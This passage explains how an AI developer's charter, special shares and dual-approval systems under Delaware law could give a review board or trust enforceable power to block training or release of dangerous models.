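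The Class T stock held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust carries no such veto. If the company refused to seat a director the trust had elected, the trust could ask the Court of Chancery to decide who held the seat, but its shares don't entitle it to a court order stopping a release. A developer could instead issue a share whose holder must consent before the company trains, widely uses or releases a model above a set danger threshold. Under Delaware law, the company generally could not amend its charter to weaken that share's powers without the holder's agreement.

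Finally, the charter can give some of the directors' powers to other people, which section 141(a) of the same law expressly allows. No AI developer is known to have done this for a review board. The members might then owe stockholders the same duties as directors, and a stockholder could sue Solheim over a costly block. The charter can protect her from paying damages for an honest mistake. It should also state that members may sue to enforce their own vote, because a judge found that Ben & Jerry's independent directors had no right to sue on their company's behalf. The directors and a majority of the stockholders could still amend the charter, so this power is safest when a trust also holds a special share.

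All of these lawsuits take longer than a release, which takes minutes. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy. The charter should therefore require 14 days' written notice before each step that needs a vote, so that members have time to reach a judge first. A developer could also set up its systems so that wide access to a new model requires approval from both management and the board's own staff. An executive who wanted to ignore the vote would then have to ask engineers to disable the approval requirement, and some of them would probably tell the board.
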